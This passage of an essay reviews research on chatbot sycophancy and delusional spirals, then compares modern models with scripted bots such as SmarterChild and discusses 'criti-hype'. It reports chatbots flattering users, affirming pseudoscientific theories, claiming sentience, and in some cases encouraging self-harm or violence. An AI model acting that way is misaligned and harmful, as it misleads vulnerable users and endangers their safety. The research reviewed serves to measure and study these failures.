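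It is uncertain how much sycophancy people meet in practice, partly because researchers usually test models through the interface that software developers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared this interface with the ordinary apps for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The apps were generally more sycophantic, so most published tests may understate the problem.

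One of their measures doesn't require judging who was right. They gave each system the same quarrel twice, told once by each side, and counted how often it found both sides blameless. DeepSeek did this for 43% of the quarrels in its app and 82.3% through the developers' interface, the reverse of the general pattern. Companies can evidently change the behaviour greatly through the settings around a model, which is some reason for optimism. The Oxford study of warmth training had found that a company's choices can also make the behaviour worse.

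### Delusions and crises

Joseph Weizenbaum was alarmed by users' delusion that ELIZA understood them, but the program could do little to encourage other delusions. If a user announced a theory of faster-than-light travel, ELIZA could only turn the statement into a question. A language model can supply equations, a name for the theory and a list of people to contact.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, and all of them at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. The researchers used another language model to classify the messages and checked samples by hand. The model classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic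 in some way. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The chatbots were inconsistent when users were in danger. After 69 messages in which people expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of hurting themselves, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users also expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a confusion of the two figures.)

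These numbers come from a small group of people who came forward because something had gone badly wrong, many of them through a support group. The researchers also left out records that showed no delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such episodes are, or whether these people would have become ill without a chatbot. Moore and colleagues mention a large review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. That is better evidence that doctors see such cases, but case notes can't establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

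The group's second study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models by having each one write the next reply in 589 conversation excerpts from 18 of these users. The original replies contained delusional material, such as a claim to be conscious, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

That overstates the improvement, because the researchers had deliberately selected conversations that went badly. When they reran GPT-4o on the same conversations, it produced such material only 50.3% of the time. The fall from about 50% to 16% is the fairer comparison, and still large. Other developers' models varied widely. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced such material about 70% of the time, and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B about 13%. Newer or larger models were not reliably better than older or smaller ones.

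When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports OpenAI's admission, after Adam Raine's death, that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The method is limited because each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already handled badly, and a better model might have kept it from reaching that point.

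The month-long trials of friendly chatbots set people short daily conversations, so they would probably have missed cases like these.

### Were hand-written answers safer?

Hsu says SmarterChild avoided such errors because its replies were written by hand, and also considers its answers more accurate than those of later voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

Scripts can be wrong, and the Air Canada chatbot's bad advice on bereavement fares probably came from one. But Hsu is right about the main point. SmarterChild couldn't invent a lawsuit, and it couldn't tell a man that his physics would change the world unless someone on the content team had written that sentence.

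SmarterChild avoided these problems mostly because it could do so little. It looked up film casts and baseball scores, and most of its users were just chatting. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, its hallucination rate and accuracy would probably both have been close to zero. Nobody relied on it to explain a diagnosis, because it couldn't. If a suicidal teenager had typed something that matched no pattern, it would have apologised and asked for clarification, which would have been harmless in itself but no help.

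Scripts are still worth using for their safety when a job is narrow and mistakes have serious consequences. An airline, for example, can have a lawyer approve one paragraph on bereavement fares and show it to everyone who asks. The same method could not have made a general assistant safe, because nobody can write answers in advance to questions that nobody has anticipated.

### Believing the sales pitch

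Another reason for the gaps is that critics got much of their information from the companies they criticised. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, later called this habit "criti-hype". Critics who do this accept the sellers' account of what a technology can do, but call it terrible instead of wonderful. Vice described criti-hype as a kind of techno-doomerism and admitted that its own technology site was often fond of it.

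Steeves and Kerr fit the description fairly well. The most alarming parts of their case rest on what people at ActiveBuddy hoped for, such as bots that would become users' "actual friends" and logs that would reveal users' emotions and schedules. In practice, the company found hardly anyone willing to pay for SmarterChild.

A sales pitch lists what a product will do when it works, so a critic who starts from the pitch will think about harms that come from success, such as a bot that is too persuasive or too lovable. The critic is less likely to think about a bot making things up, because no company advertises that. This was a bigger problem than companies exaggerating a bot's powers.

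This charge shouldn't be taken too far, though. Steeves and Kerr did notice that ActiveBuddy's privacy policy was more modest than its plans, and much of what the company promised came true about 20 years later in other companies' products. Vinsel has since made a stronger version of the complaint. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 essay in which he laments that critical researchers prefer hyped technologies that few people use to the ones already causing harm. In 2005 that advice would have led Kerr to study spam and data brokers, which were hurting many more people than ELLEgirlBuddy was. But we would then have lost a warning about friendly bots that store what people confide in them, which describes Character.AI rather well.

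### Shops and toys

The critics also classified chatbots by what they were in 2005. Lawyers saw a new kind of shop assistant and asked about misleading sales and privacy, while psychologists and philosophers saw a new kind of toy or pet and asked about false affection. These were sensible questions about Nicole and robot dogs. But people don't ask shop assistants or toys to check their code or tell them whether a lump needs a doctor, so the critics had little reason to consider what would happen if the answer was wrong.

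As late as the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Slater published an essay on chatbots that didn't discuss whether their answers are true. Slater mentions Tay, then argues that chatbots mainly connect people to the marketplace and worries that they turn conversation into a commodity.

Treating chatbots as a consumer protection issue mattered because consumer law offers remedies such as consent, disclosure and refunds, which would not make an assistant more accurate or stop it from agreeing with a paranoid user. Those problems require tests before release, and critics of scripted bots had no reason to ask for them when anybody could read the script.

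Early critics expected chatbots to act as friends and overlooked their role as advisers, whereas OpenAI built an adviser and overlooked that people would treat it as a friend. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus. Two decades earlier, Kerr had published on people confiding in chatbots.

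### Who came close?

Some early writers did see parts of the problem. Heckman and Wobbrock advised in 2000 that a sales program should say when it has no answer, a behaviour that AA-Omniscience now rewards. The American model law on electronic contracts noted in 1999 that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. Curtis Karnow designed his insurance registry for programs whose mistakes would be hard to trace to anyone. Even Reynolds and Picard hedged, writing that computers couldn't be ethical on their own "as they are currently designed".

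Robert Hoffer made the clearest argument against letting machine learning choose a bot's replies, but he made it in 2016, the year Microsoft released Tay, so he was responding to the new technology more than forecasting it.

Kerr came closest to anticipating an assistant that invents facts for someone who trusts it. In 1999 he described programs that would make agreements their owners had neither known about nor predicted, and by 2005 he was describing programs that people trusted as friends. But the unpredictable programs he had studied bought and sold things, and the friendly ones ran on scripts, so he had no example of a program that was both unpredictable and trusted as a friend.
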